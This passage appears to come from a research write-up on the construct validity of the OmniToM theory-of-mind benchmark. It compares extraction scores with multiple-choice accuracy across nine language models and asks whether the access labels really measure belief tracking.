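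A separate score for a component may not measure that component. A model could correctly represent what Bob saw and still give the wrong value for Knowledge Access, which records who shares a belief. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Scores meant to measure the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and scores for different abilities should do so less (discriminant validity).

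OmniToM tests the same stories in two ways, and the results agree moderately. Across nine models, the rank correlation between extraction scores and multiple-choice accuracy is 0.40. It rises to 0.81 without Gemma, which came second on extraction and last on the multiple-choice questions. Gemma therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, but nine models are too few to tell whether it is an exception.

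The false-belief stories allow a rough check of the diagnosis that models fail the questions because they track access poorly. If that is right, models that label access more accurately should answer better, and accuracy on other labels should predict the answers less well. The rank correlation with question accuracy is 0.70 for Knowledge Access, 0.78 for Truth Status and 0.97 for Representation. Representation, the label for whether a belief is stated or inferred, has the highest correlation, although nobody has to classify Bob's belief that way to say where he will look.

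General ability could produce all three correlations, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. A fairer test would use many more models and compare the access labels with a separate measure of access, such as FANToM's questions about who knows a fact. If the labels measure access, they should agree with results on those questions more closely than Representation does.
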